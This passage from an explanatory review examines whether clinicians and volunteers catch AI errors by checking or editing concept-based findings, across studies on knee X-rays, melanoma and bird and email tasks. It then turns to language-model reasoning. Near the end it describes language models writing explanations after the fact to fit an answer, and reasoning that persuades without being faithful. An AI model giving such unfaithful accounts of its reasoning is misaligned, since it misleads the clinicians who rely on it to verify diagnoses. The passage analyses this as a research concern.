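Clinicians sometimes misread findings, and the formula uses their corrections whether or not they are right. If the knee in the first example actually had no spurs, changing the spur score from 0 to 2 would turn a reasonable grade of 1.2 into a wrong grade of 3.0.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with the robots, using a bottleneck model that had the right list of seven concepts. Without corrections, it was 84.5% accurate, compared with 88% for an ordinary network with no concepts. The table shows the bottleneck model's accuracy after corrections from three sources.

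| Source of corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, right about 80% of the time | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped more by correcting one concept, which the software chose as the most likely to change the answer, than by correcting all of them. When the expert corrected more concepts, its mistakes outweighed the benefit. The same would apply to the knee list, where correction helps only on findings that the clinician reads better than the model does. For example, if a model scores about 90% of findings correctly and a clinician about 80%, replacing all ten of the model's scores with the clinician's would raise the expected number of wrong scores from one to two.

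The language model was right as often as the expert overall, yet its corrections made the answers slightly worse. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that needed correcting most often, where it did no better than chance. Swapping only the two correctors' answers about knees also swapped their results. A clinician's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be. The clinician needs to be good at judging the findings the AI gets wrong, and may struggle with them too if they are hard to see on the scan.

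People can correct only the findings on the list. In another version of the task, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was missing from the training data, so the list had no entry for it. With every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, criticise the assumption that people know when to correct a model and are always right when they do. Their model learns which findings to estimate itself and which to hand to a person. In training, a wrong estimate by the model costs 1, while asking the person costs a fixed amount λ (unrelated to the λ in joint training), plus 1 if the person is wrong. It follows that the model should ask only when:

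model's chance of error > λ + person's chance of error

If λ is 0.05 and a radiologist misjudges bone spurs 20% of the time, the model should query the radiologist about spurs only when its own chance of misjudging them is above 25%.

This could spare clinicians from searching the whole list for mistakes, but they may never look at a finding the model predicts with high confidence, even if it is wrong. The result also depends heavily on λ. When Pugnana and colleagues set λ so that asking carried almost no penalty and simulated a person who was always right, the system handed over every case. They simulated people who were 100%, 80% and 60% accurate, but a hospital would have to measure each clinician's accuracy on each finding. That accuracy may change when the clinician is tired or the image is poor.

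### Right diagnoses with wrong findings

A clinician who checks a list of findings will also find mistakes when the diagnosis is correct. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in five sets of medical images, including the knee X-rays. For a standard concept bottleneck model, 46% of correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong finding, even though the researchers counted only a few of the most heavily weighted findings.

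That is far more than in the invented example of 1,000 cases, where 10% of the correct diagnoses had a visible fault. In that example, the clinician caught about 22 of the AI's errors and made 9 new ones by rejecting correct diagnoses. If 46% of the correct diagnoses had a visible fault and nothing else changed, the clinician would make about 42 new errors while still catching about 22, so checking would do more harm than good.

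Nahiduzzaman and colleagues developed ReCAP to give the clinician a shorter and more accurate list of findings. It requests findings from the first network one at a time, each time choosing the one that should best separate patients with different diagnoses. To decide whether the network should give an answer, the software runs it repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Once the diagnosis is certain enough, ReCAP stops requesting findings and removes any that make almost no difference to the diagnosis.

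Across the five datasets, 9.6% of ReCAP's correct diagnoses relied on a wrong finding, compared with 27.1% for the best earlier method. ReCAP used about two findings per patient and was slightly more accurate than the other methods. On the knee X-rays, the share of patients whose list contained no wrong finding rose from 65.8% with a standard bottleneck model to 90.4%. Part of this improvement comes from showing fewer findings, because a shorter list has fewer chances to include a wrong one. Removing unimportant findings shortened the average knee list from 5.4 to 2.9 and raised the share of patients with no wrong finding by about two percentage points.

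No clinicians took part, so it is unclear whether people would trust or check these lists appropriately. The knee results also suggest a limit to what checking could achieve. ReCAP gave the wrong grade to 25.2% of patients, but only 9.6% of patients had a wrong finding on their list. So at least 15.6% of patients, more than three in five of those graded wrongly, had a list with no mistakes. A clinician who confirmed every finding on those lists and then accepted the grade would have missed the error. These errors may occur because ReCAP records each finding only as present or absent, while the grade depends on severity.

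## Melanoma: named skin features shown to dermatologists

Few researchers have shown clinicians lists of this kind. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies in which clinicians evaluated concept-based explanations. In one of the largest experiments on the subject, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that tells melanomas from nevi (moles) and tested it with 116 clinicians. The system uses dermoscopic images, which are close-up pictures that doctors take through a lit magnifier.

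### Two features make a melanoma

The system's network predicts which named features a lesion has. Ten features on its list point to melanoma, including grey patterns, white lines and thick branched lines. Eight, such as having only one pattern and one colour, point to a mole. If the system detects at least two melanoma features, it diagnoses melanoma.

Doctors use similar rules. *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* describes a seven-point checklist that gives two points for each of three major signs and one point for each of four minor signs. A score of three or more means melanoma, so no single sign is enough here either.

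The diagnosis depends only on the feature count, so the features form a true bottleneck, and a clinician who knows the rule can redo the last step mentally. For example, if a melanoma has thick branched lines and a grey area, the system should count two features and diagnose melanoma. If it misses the grey area, it counts only one and diagnoses a mole. Conversely, if a harmless mole has thick branched lines and the system mistakes a reflection for white lines, it counts two features and diagnoses melanoma.

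A clinician could catch the invented feature by looking for the white lines and not finding them. The missed feature is harder to catch, as were the unmarked cancers on the mammograms. But the system also lists mole features, and a clinician might notice that "only one pattern and only one colour" contradicts a visible patch of grey.

Many mistakes about features don't affect the diagnosis. If the system reports four melanoma features and one isn't there, the other three are still enough for a diagnosis of melanoma. The list can also be correct when the diagnosis is wrong, for example if a melanoma shows only one of the ten features.

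The screen named each feature the system detected and labelled it "strong evidence" or "some evidence". It also outlined where in the lesion the system found each feature with strong evidence, or the most likely feature if none was strong. The outlines came from a heatmap, but the feature's name told the clinician what to look for inside each one. Chanda and colleagues also trained the network to keep its heatmaps close to regions that dermatologists had outlined. When a melanoma diagnosis depended on one strong and one weak feature, the clinician had to find the weak one without an outline.

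Using the features did not make the system less accurate. Its *balanced accuracy* (the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of moles that it classified correctly) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

### What the features added to the diagnosis

Each clinician diagnosed 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, and one repeat. In the first phase, they had no AI and chose features from the list to explain their diagnoses. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with only the AI's diagnosis (label-only support). After at least two more weeks, they saw the images again with the diagnosis, the named features and the outlines.

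| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |
| Melanomas that clinicians would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
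| Moles that clinicians would leave in place | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |

Seeing the AI's diagnosis alone improved clinicians' accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding the named features raised accuracy by a further 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). With the features, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. Even with the features, clinicians were less accurate on average than the AI, so a clinician who copied its diagnoses would probably have scored higher.

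The features did not help the clinicians reject wrong diagnoses. They accepted about 63 of every 100 wrong diagnoses without the features and 68 with them (95% confidence interval for the change: −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points). This result from Chanda and colleagues does not show that the features increased over-reliance, but it almost rules out the benefit a checkable list is supposed to bring, because the interval extends to only about one fewer accepted error per 100.

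That estimate is rough, because the AI was wrong on only about three of the images each clinician saw. The clinicians were also often wrong without any AI, so some of the 63% would have been their own mistakes.

Clinicians' agreement with the AI seems to have risen whether the AI was right or wrong. The published figures imply an increase of about two points for correct diagnoses, alongside the 4.8 points for wrong ones. If clinicians had been checking the features, their agreement should have risen for correct diagnoses and fallen for wrong ones. The features seem to have made the AI more persuasive in general rather than helped clinicians judge individual cases.

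The last two rows of the table matter most to patients. Clinicians could mistake a melanoma for a mole but still recommend removing it, which would protect the patient. The removal figures, like the average confidence and trust ratings, come from an earlier version of the paper that Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title. When clinicians saw the features, they recommended removing almost no additional melanomas and slightly more harmless lesions. The paper gives no significance test for these differences, but even a small increase would mean many unnecessary removals in a clinic, where most lesions are harmless.

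Dermatologists' confidence and trust both showed small but statistically significant increases when the features appeared. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12% and 18%, although the table shows a rise of only a quarter of a point. They apparently averaged the percentage changes for individual images, which gives a lot of weight to ratings that started low.

Clinicians hardly reacted to warnings that a diagnosis rested on weak evidence, although such warnings should make people more cautious. Their average trust rating for the AI's diagnosis was 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it had strong evidence for none. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was only slightly lower when the system had no strong evidence (7.69, compared with 7.82).

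### Clinicians name different features

Like the annotators in Bogani's experiments, clinicians often disagree about which features are present, as the first phase of the study suggests. Chanda and colleagues compared the features that different clinicians had chosen for the same image, using this score:

overlap = 2 × number of features both chose / (number one chose + number the other chose)

If two clinicians each name two features and share one, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. The overlap averaged 0.28 across 5,165 pairs of answers. The median was close to zero, so the clinicians shared no features in about half of the pairs.

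The features named by the AI and by a clinician had an average overlap of 0.27, which Chanda and colleagues describe as strong alignment. This is a fair result for the AI, since its features differed from a clinician's about as much as another clinician's would. But a mismatch in features is a poor warning sign of a wrong diagnosis, much like the faulty retinal maps, because the AI and the clinician had no feature in common on about half of the images, while the AI's diagnosis was wrong on only about a fifth.

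The overlap score probably exaggerates the disagreement. Two clinicians who reach different diagnoses will mostly choose from different halves of the list, and a clinician who names one feature hasn't ruled out the others. The overlap was 0.46 when the clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, but only 0.23 when both diagnosed a mole.

The figure for moles was low partly because of a "feature" called melanoma simulator, the AI's most common explanation for diagnosing a mole. The 14 dermatologists who labelled the training images knew each lesion's true diagnosis, and one of them had chosen this label for most of the moles. The label seems to mean little more than that a mole looks like a melanoma, which a doctor can say only after learning that the lesion is a mole. A clinician can't check it against the image, and it lets the diagnosis enter the list of features, much as leakage does.

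Other studies have measured agreement on individual features more directly. Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, asked leading experts to submit textbook examples of 31 features. Twenty experts then marked the features on 248 of these images, five to an image. Agreement was good or excellent for only 14 of the 31 features. The experts also disagreed about location, giving different answers for 81.5% of the small patches that any of them marked.

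Some features were much easier to agree on than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, shiny white streaks scored 0.89. Pseudopods, which are finger-like projections at the edge of a lesion, scored 0.22, and a mixture of differently shaped blood vessels scored 0.18. Chanda's list includes features similar to all three. A clinician who can't find white lines that the AI reports therefore has a fairly good reason to doubt it, but much less reason if the missing feature is pseudopods.

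The ranking depends partly on the method. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) used 200 ordinary clinical images and a different measure of agreement. White streaks again ranked first among the structures typical of melanoma, but scored only 0.55. Mixed blood vessels scored 0.48 and structureless brown areas 0.05.

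*Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, the report of an online consensus meeting, found fair to good agreement between experts on the diagnosis when they used standard diagnostic methods, but poor agreement on most individual features. The same experts were consistent with their own earlier answers, so each seems to have a stable idea of what a feature looks like, but these ideas differ between experts. A clinician could therefore be quite sure that the AI is wrong about a feature when a colleague would agree with the AI.

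*Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* notes that inconsistent teaching may explain some of the disagreement about skin features, so better training might help. For now, clinicians who check an AI's list of features are checking something they agree on less than they agree on the diagnosis.

### The eye-tracking study

A later experiment by the same group had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists while they diagnosed 16 lesions, eight of them melanomas. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis, then saw them again at least two weeks later with the diagnosis and an explanation. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013).

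The improvement was about one extra correct answer for every two dermatologists. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% among the 51 whose eye movements the researchers tracked by webcam, and from 84.0% to 86.3% among the 25 who wore a dedicated eye tracker. The second increase was not significant (p = 0.31), which is unsurprising in such a small group.

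The 25 dermatologists with the dedicated tracker gave 400 answers in each phase. With the explanations, they agreed with the AI 13 more times and gave nine more correct answers. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, an extra agreement adds a correct answer if the AI was right and removes one if it was wrong, so the dermatologists must have accepted 11 more correct diagnoses and two more wrong ones. These differences are small, but they suggest that the explanations helped by persuading people to accept good advice, not by helping them catch errors.

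The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points per image when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed. The averages were 19.6 and 14.2 without explanations, and 22.7 and 16.7 with them. Disagreement may have prompted a closer look, a closer look may have led to disagreement, or difficult lesions may have caused both. The overall increase with explanations is also hard to interpret because there was more on the screen to look at. These counts don't show whether anyone compared a named feature with the lesion.

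Chanda and colleagues also analysed the images that the AI got wrong and found no significant difference between the two phases. They mention this in one sentence in the section on eye movements, so it apparently concerns how much the dermatologists looked at those images. They don't report how often the dermatologists followed the wrong diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the explanations reduced over-reliance.

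Experience made no clear difference to how much dermatologists benefited from the features. A table in an earlier version of the paper, posted under the same title (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024), shows gains of about two to three points among dermatologists with one to ten years of experience and 0.4 points among those with more than ten. The correlation between experience and benefit was close to zero. In the 2024 study of 116 clinicians, those more involved in dermoscopy gained slightly more from the features (a correlation of 0.2), and those who rarely used it became less accurate. Both results could be right, because one study measured experience in years and the other by involvement in dermoscopy.

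### A diagnosis that no longer depends on the features

The researchers changed the system between the two studies. They could train the original only on images on which dermatologists had marked features, which limited how well it diagnosed new lesions. For the eye-tracking study, they gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so that images without marked features could also help train the diagnosis output.

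This removed the bottleneck and made the features a parallel output, although the two outputs still share most of the network. Suppose the new system wrongly reports white lines in a harmless mole and diagnoses melanoma. Removing the white lines could have brought the count below two and changed the diagnosis in the original system, but it would not change the diagnosis in the new one. The new system could also diagnose melanoma while listing only features of a mole.

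Dermatologists couldn't see this change from the wording on the screen, which read "The AI predicted Melanoma because of" a feature, such as pseudopods on part of the lesion's edge. This was roughly true of the original system, although it needed two features to predict melanoma. The new system's network found the feature in the image it was diagnosing, but its design doesn't make the feature a reason for the diagnosis.

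The features could still help dermatologists notice pseudopods they had overlooked. This is consistent with the results for the 25 dermatologists, who improved mostly by accepting correct diagnoses. But the improvement in the eye-tracking study is evidence for showing features beside a diagnosis, not for computing the diagnosis from them.

The change also seems to have made little difference to accuracy on unfamiliar images. On images from a clinic that had supplied no training data, the new system's balanced accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 77.1% for an ordinary network. On lesions from the same sources as its training images, the new system scored 86.5% and the ordinary network 83.6%.

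### Why the results differed

Chanda and colleagues offer three reasons why explanations improved accuracy in the eye-tracking study but not significantly in the earlier one. In the eye-tracking study, the dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, whereas the earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust. The AI was also more accurate than in the earlier study, and the screen showed only the feature the system was most confident about instead of every feature it detected.

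The extra ratings are a weak explanation, because the earlier participants gave these ratings both with and without the features. They could matter only if they left people with less patience for reading the explanations. A more accurate AI is a more likely explanation, since agreeing with the AI more often leads to more correct answers when its advice is usually right. If so, the benefit would depend on the AI being right, and would be weak evidence that the features help dermatologists catch its errors.

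Showing a single feature probably made the explanation easier to use, and Chanda and colleagues point out that a single feature is also more likely to be correct. But this display leaves out the doubtful features, which may be the most useful ones for catching an error. A shorter list can make people more accurate overall while giving them fewer chances to notice that the AI has misread the lesion.

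The studies changed all these things at once, along with the design of the system, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Perhaps none did, since a rough calculation from the p-values suggests that the difference between the two gains, 0.9 and 2.8 points, could well be chance.

Another problem is that both studies always showed the explanations last, with the same images in the same sequence, so participants had more practice by the time they saw them, as in Bernstein's study of chest X-rays. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The research they cite concerns radiology, but it probably applies to skin lesions too. Their reply doesn't cover other kinds of practice, such as getting used to the task or deciding how far to trust this AI.

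Practice could account for some or all of the 2.8-point gain, and for the smaller gain in the earlier study. Participants in the earlier study had also spent the first phase naming and outlining features on the same lesions, so the AI's features may have added less. Giving half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of practice.

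## Experiments in which people could change the model's findings

The dermatologists in Chanda's experiments could read the AI's list of features, but they couldn't edit it to see whether the diagnosis changed. Editing is the main attraction of concept bottleneck models, but most of the evidence for it comes from software simulations in which the wrong findings were already identified. In a few experiments, people have had to find the mistakes themselves.

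### Twelve dermatology experts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. Every image showed either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model estimated 22 clinical features, such as "plaque" and "scale", and computed its diagnosis from them. It was right about seven of the ten images. The experts could move a slider for each feature between "not present" and "present", and the model then updated its diagnosis. Half of the experts also saw heatmaps.

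The experts changed a feature in only 32 of their 120 readings, and five of the 12 experts never changed one. They agreed with the model in 81.8% of the 88 readings where they changed nothing, about 12 percentage points above its accuracy, and with its original diagnosis in 65.6% of the 32 readings where they changed a feature. Furby and colleagues conclude that experts trusted the model too much when they left the features alone, and that changing features brought their trust closer to the level its accuracy justified.

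Agreement rates can't show this. If a model gets seven of ten cases right, an expert who rejects only its three errors agrees with it 70% of the time, and so does an expert who rejects three of its answers at random. The experts also chose when to use the sliders. They probably used them more when a diagnosis looked doubtful, and would then have agreed less in those readings even if the sliders had no effect.

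Furby and colleagues also report that agreement rose to 78.1% after experts changed the features, but this figure counts agreement with any diagnosis the model showed at any point. There were only two possible diagnoses, so an expert whose changes switched the model's diagnosis had seen both and was counted as agreeing whichever one they chose. Agreement with the model's final diagnosis was 65.6%, the same as before the changes.

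The changes mostly didn't improve the model's own diagnoses either, even though they left the list of features at least as accurate as before. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighs features differently from dermatologists. Leakage could have the same effect, and features as general as "plaque" may not separate these two conditions well. Nearly half of the changes don't look like corrections, because the experts moved a slider only partway or moved the same one several times, perhaps to see how the model would react.

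The experts were right in 78.3% of readings with the model's help, compared with 70% for the model alone. The seven who used the sliders scored 78.6% and the five who didn't scored 78.0%. If the experts chose between only two diagnoses, these averages imply that they accepted about half of the model's wrong diagnoses and about nine in ten of its right ones. But, as Bogani and colleagues point out, the study had no unaided or label-only group, so the experts might have scored 78% without any AI.

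### Blackjack with two models

Furby's second experiment did have a label-only group. The experiment's 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The model read the cards, estimated concepts such as the total value of the player's hand, and used them to recommend a move. One version recommended the best move 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. The table shows how often participants chose the best move, leaving out the groups that also saw heatmaps.

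| Participants saw | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move and editable concepts, but changed none | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move and editable concepts, and changed some | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts improved accuracy over seeing the move alone (p = 0.042 on a one-tailed test). With the less accurate model, participants who changed concepts also did much better than those who could have but didn't. However, Furby and colleagues assigned people to editable concepts, and participants chose whether to change them. The average accuracy for everyone who had editable concepts must lie between the values in the last two rows. With the less accurate model, it is probably near 80%, about the same as for people who could only look at the concepts. With the more accurate model, it is below the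 91.0% for people who could only look.

Each group had only 13 people, so these differences could be due to chance. Participants played unaided only in their first game, when they had the least practice.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two much larger experiments with volunteers from an online recruitment platform. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Participants worked with no AI, with only the model's label, with the label and six concepts, or with the label and six concepts they could switch on and off.

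Everyone classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The instructions for the AI groups warned that the system could make mistakes. Nobody learned whether their answers were right, but the five most accurate people in each group received a £5 bonus.

| Participants saw | Correct, emails | Correct, birds | Correct, birds the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% | 74% |
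| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

Someone who copied the model every time would have scored 80%, and even the best groups scored only about three points higher. The groups with concepts did not differ significantly from the label-only group in overall accuracy in either task.

The email experiment produced the best evidence so far that showing concepts helps people resist an AI's errors. On emails the model got wrong, participants who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw fixed concepts (p = .047, corrected for the researchers' 12 comparisons). Showing the concepts did not lower participants' accuracy on emails the model got right.

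People with no AI did about as well on the misclassified emails as people who saw concepts. The concepts therefore seem to have cancelled the harm done by a wrong label, without making people better at spotting fraud than they were alone. The result rests on only six misclassified emails, and the group that could edit the concepts did not do significantly better on those six than the label-only group.

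On the bird photographs the model classified correctly, all three AI groups were significantly more accurate than the unaided group. None was on the photographs it got wrong. For those errors, Bogani and colleagues report 60% accuracy among people with editable concepts. The other averages imply roughly 70% for unaided participants and 50% to 55% for those who saw the label alone or with fixed concepts. The differences from the unaided group were not significant, but they don't suggest that the concepts helped people catch more errors than they would have caught alone.

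Unlike the label-only group, the concept groups also read a short guide before starting, which explained the six concepts and which answer each one pointed to. The guide alone could have taught people what to look for. This seems especially plausible for the emails, because giving the model the true value of every concept would hardly have reduced its errors, so many of them probably occurred without a wrong concept that people could have noticed.

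Confidence and trust changed less than accuracy did. Confidence was the same in all four email groups, and in the bird task only people with editable concepts were significantly more confident than unaided participants. Overall trust in the AI didn't differ significantly between displays. People who had changed concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system would outperform a novice, possibly because they had seen its mistakes.

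### Which concepts people changed

Participants changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones. In the email task, they changed 22% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 9% of those it had got right. In the bird task, the figures were 33% and 5%. Of the participants who could edit concepts, 36% in the email task and 35% in the bird task never did, and these averages include them. Among the rest, the rates work out to about a third of the wrong email concepts and half of the wrong bird concepts, so even people who made changes left many mistakes in place.

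Whether such changes make the list more accurate depends on how many mistakes it contained. If w is the share of concepts the model gets wrong, changes to the emails' concepts remove more mistakes than they add only when:

0.22 × w > 0.09 × (1 − w)

This requires the model to get more than 29% of the concepts wrong. For birds, the threshold is 13%. On test data, the email model got about 10% of concepts wrong and the bird model about 38%. The bird figure is probably too high, because the test labels describe the species and some features weren't visible in every photograph. On these numbers, participants' changes would have improved the bird lists but made the email lists worse. This may understate how well the email participants did, since some may have switched off a correct concept to see what happened and then restored it.

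People's corrections can also make a model's answer worse. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 online volunteers to each describe 28 features of two birds and say how likely each possible description was. The volunteers tended to overstate high probabilities, and some were poor judges of their own certainty. When the researchers used these answers to correct a concept-based model, some corrections fixed a wrong classification, but others made a right one wrong.

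### Did the corrections cause the right answers?

In the bird task, participants who could edit concepts were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed a concept and 79% of those where they didn't (p < .001). This gap doesn't show that the changes improved accuracy, because it can appear even when changes have no effect.

Suppose half of the participants are careful and get 90% of the birds right, while the other half are hasty and get 75% right. The careful ones change a concept on 60% of the photographs and the hasty ones on 10%, but these changes never affect anyone's answer. Accuracy would then be 88% on photographs where participants changed a concept and 80% on those where they didn't.

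Bogani and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for some participants being more accurate than others, and the gap remained. That doesn't rule out the same person looking more closely at some photographs than at others. Participants may also have settled on an answer before changing any concepts. The instructions asked them to adjust the concepts to match their own view even when they agreed with the model's classification, so someone who had already recognised a Savannah sparrow might then have switched on the "striped chest" concept. In the email task, participants were right 82% of the time when they changed a concept and 83% when they didn't.

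Bogani and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 30 people in the bird task who never used the editable concepts. Excluding them raised the accuracy of the editable-concepts group from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than that of the label-only group (p = .049). But the label-only group still included people who would have ignored editable concepts if given them. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that removing participants for something they did after the experiment began can distort its results in this way.

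Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to edit may have been more motivated. They doubt that this explains everything, because leaving out non-users brought no comparable improvement in the email task. But leaving them out did raise the odds of a right answer on emails, from about 1.15 to 1.4 times those of the label-only group. For birds, the odds rose from about 1.4 to 1.9 times those of the label-only group. Changing concepts wasn't linked to better answers on emails, so the email increase probably reflects who was left in the group. A similar effect could explain much of the increase for birds.

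Even with the non-users excluded, the remaining participants did significantly better than the label-only group only on birds the model got right. On birds it got wrong, accuracy rose from 60% to 65%, which was not significantly better than with the label alone.

A fairer comparison keeps everyone in their assigned group. On birds, people with editable concepts scored 83% and people with fixed concepts scored 82%. On emails, both groups scored 83%. If having the option to edit made no difference to people who never used it, the one-point gain across the whole bird group means a gain of about 1.5 points among those who did. An experiment could measure the effect of editing more directly by randomly choosing which photographs people have to correct.

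Changing the model's input can even give people false reassurance. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) had 18 machine-learning experts make 1,400 decisions about whether to accept a model's identification of a bird. Half of the identifications were wrong. In some sessions, participants could choose which parts of the photograph the model used and watch its answer update. In the others, they saw a fixed explanation. Participants were right 73.6% of the time with the controls and 72.7% without them. When the model was wrong, these figures were 59.4% and 60.1%.

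Participants rejected a wrong identification only 52.6% of the time when it stayed the same after they changed what the model looked at, compared with 65.4% when their changes led the model to the right species. The photographs in these two sets may have differed in difficulty, but participants could plausibly have taken an unchanged answer as confirmation that it was right. In a concept bottleneck model, an answer may stay the same only because the changed concept has little weight, and most of the changes by Furby's experts did not alter the diagnosis.

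### Three conditions that don't fit the errors

Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models are more likely to help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when people change them. The bird task fits this description. Participants gave their highest confidence rating to 12% of the birds, compared with 25% of the emails, and the two team members who checked the concepts agreed more often about birds than about emails.

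But only one group did significantly better than people with label-only support when the model was wrong. That group worked with emails, a familiar task with fuzzy concepts, and couldn't change the model's findings, so none of the three conditions held. The conditions may describe when people make better use of correct advice, as the bird participants did, but that is a different benefit from catching errors.

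These two experiments can't show whether the task's familiarity or the concepts' clarity made the difference, because one paired a familiar task with unclear concepts and the other paired an unfamiliar task with clear ones. Separating the two factors would also require testing a familiar task with clear concepts and an unfamiliar task with unclear ones.

The tasks also differed in how much correcting the concepts could help. With the true concepts, the bird model classified all 59 test photographs correctly, up from 81.4% with its own predicted concepts, because the labels gave every bird of a species the same features and the six concepts together identified the species. The email model improved by less than one percentage point. Correcting concepts may therefore have looked more useful with birds simply because wrong concepts caused the model's errors there. Although the true concepts would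 have fixed every error in the bird task, people who could edit the concepts still misclassified 40% of the birds that the model got wrong.

### From volunteers to clinicians

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a 2021 survey of experiments, notes that results from online volunteers may not carry over to doctors. Some of the behaviour described in this section probably does, since five of the 12 dermatology experts ignored the editable concepts, as did about a third of Bogani's volunteers and 29 of the 52 blackjack players who had them in Furby's experiment.

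The size of any benefit is much harder to generalize from volunteers to clinicians. If the guide to the concepts produced part of the volunteers' gains, clinicians would gain less, because a radiologist already knows what a bone spur suggests. But their training should make it easier to notice that a listed finding isn't there. Expertise may also make people less dependent on the label. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a skin diagnosis study by Xu and colleagues in which lay people showed more automation bias than experienced physicians when the AI explained its answers.

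Clinicians still follow wrong advice. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians' accuracy fell from 38.6% to 29.9% after they saw an AI's wrong answer.

It is also unclear which of Bogani's tasks a medical task would resemble. Dermatologists know skin lesions far better than the volunteers knew sparrows, but they often disagree about which features a lesion has, so diagnosing melanoma may be closer to the email task. Most diagnoses also involve more than two options. Bogani and colleagues expect people to be less sure of their own answers in such tasks, which could make the concepts more useful. But they also expect these tasks to need longer lists of concepts, which take more effort to check.

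## Written reasoning from language models

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, it is not limited to findings its developers listed in advance. When asked for a diagnosis, it can write several paragraphs that name symptoms, scan findings and alternatives it has ruled out. Researchers call this step-by-step text a *chain of thought*. It looks like an intermediate output because a clinician can read it and compare it with the patient's record.

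### Steps that need not lead to the answer

In a bottleneck model, y = f(g(x)), and the diagnosis y depends only on the findings g(x). When a language model writes its reasoning r before its answer, the formula is different:

y = f(x, r)

The reasoning can influence the answer, because the model predicts each word from all the text so far. That text also includes the case x, so the answer can depend directly on the case, as in the hybrid that Koh and colleagues describe. If a clinician corrects a mistake in the reasoning and asks again, the diagnosis may stay the same.

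Sometimes the model gives its answer first and then writes an explanation to fit it, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* points out that many commercial products show users only a summary of the model's text, sometimes written by a smaller model. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such text can be persuasive without being faithful.

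In Fok and Weld's view, none of this matters much if the clinician can verify the diagnosis from the text. Whether the clinician can do so depends on which steps they can check.

### A plausible argument for the wrong cancer

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) includes several answers that GPT-4 gave about one real patient, a 59-year-old woman with pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye, and it had spread.

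When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons, it put metastatic carcinoma first, suggesting that the cancer might have spread to the eye from elsewhere. Melanoma, a different type of cancer, was not among its five diagnoses.

| Step in GPT-4's reasoning | What a clinician could check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The liver contains many masses | Abdominal scan | True |
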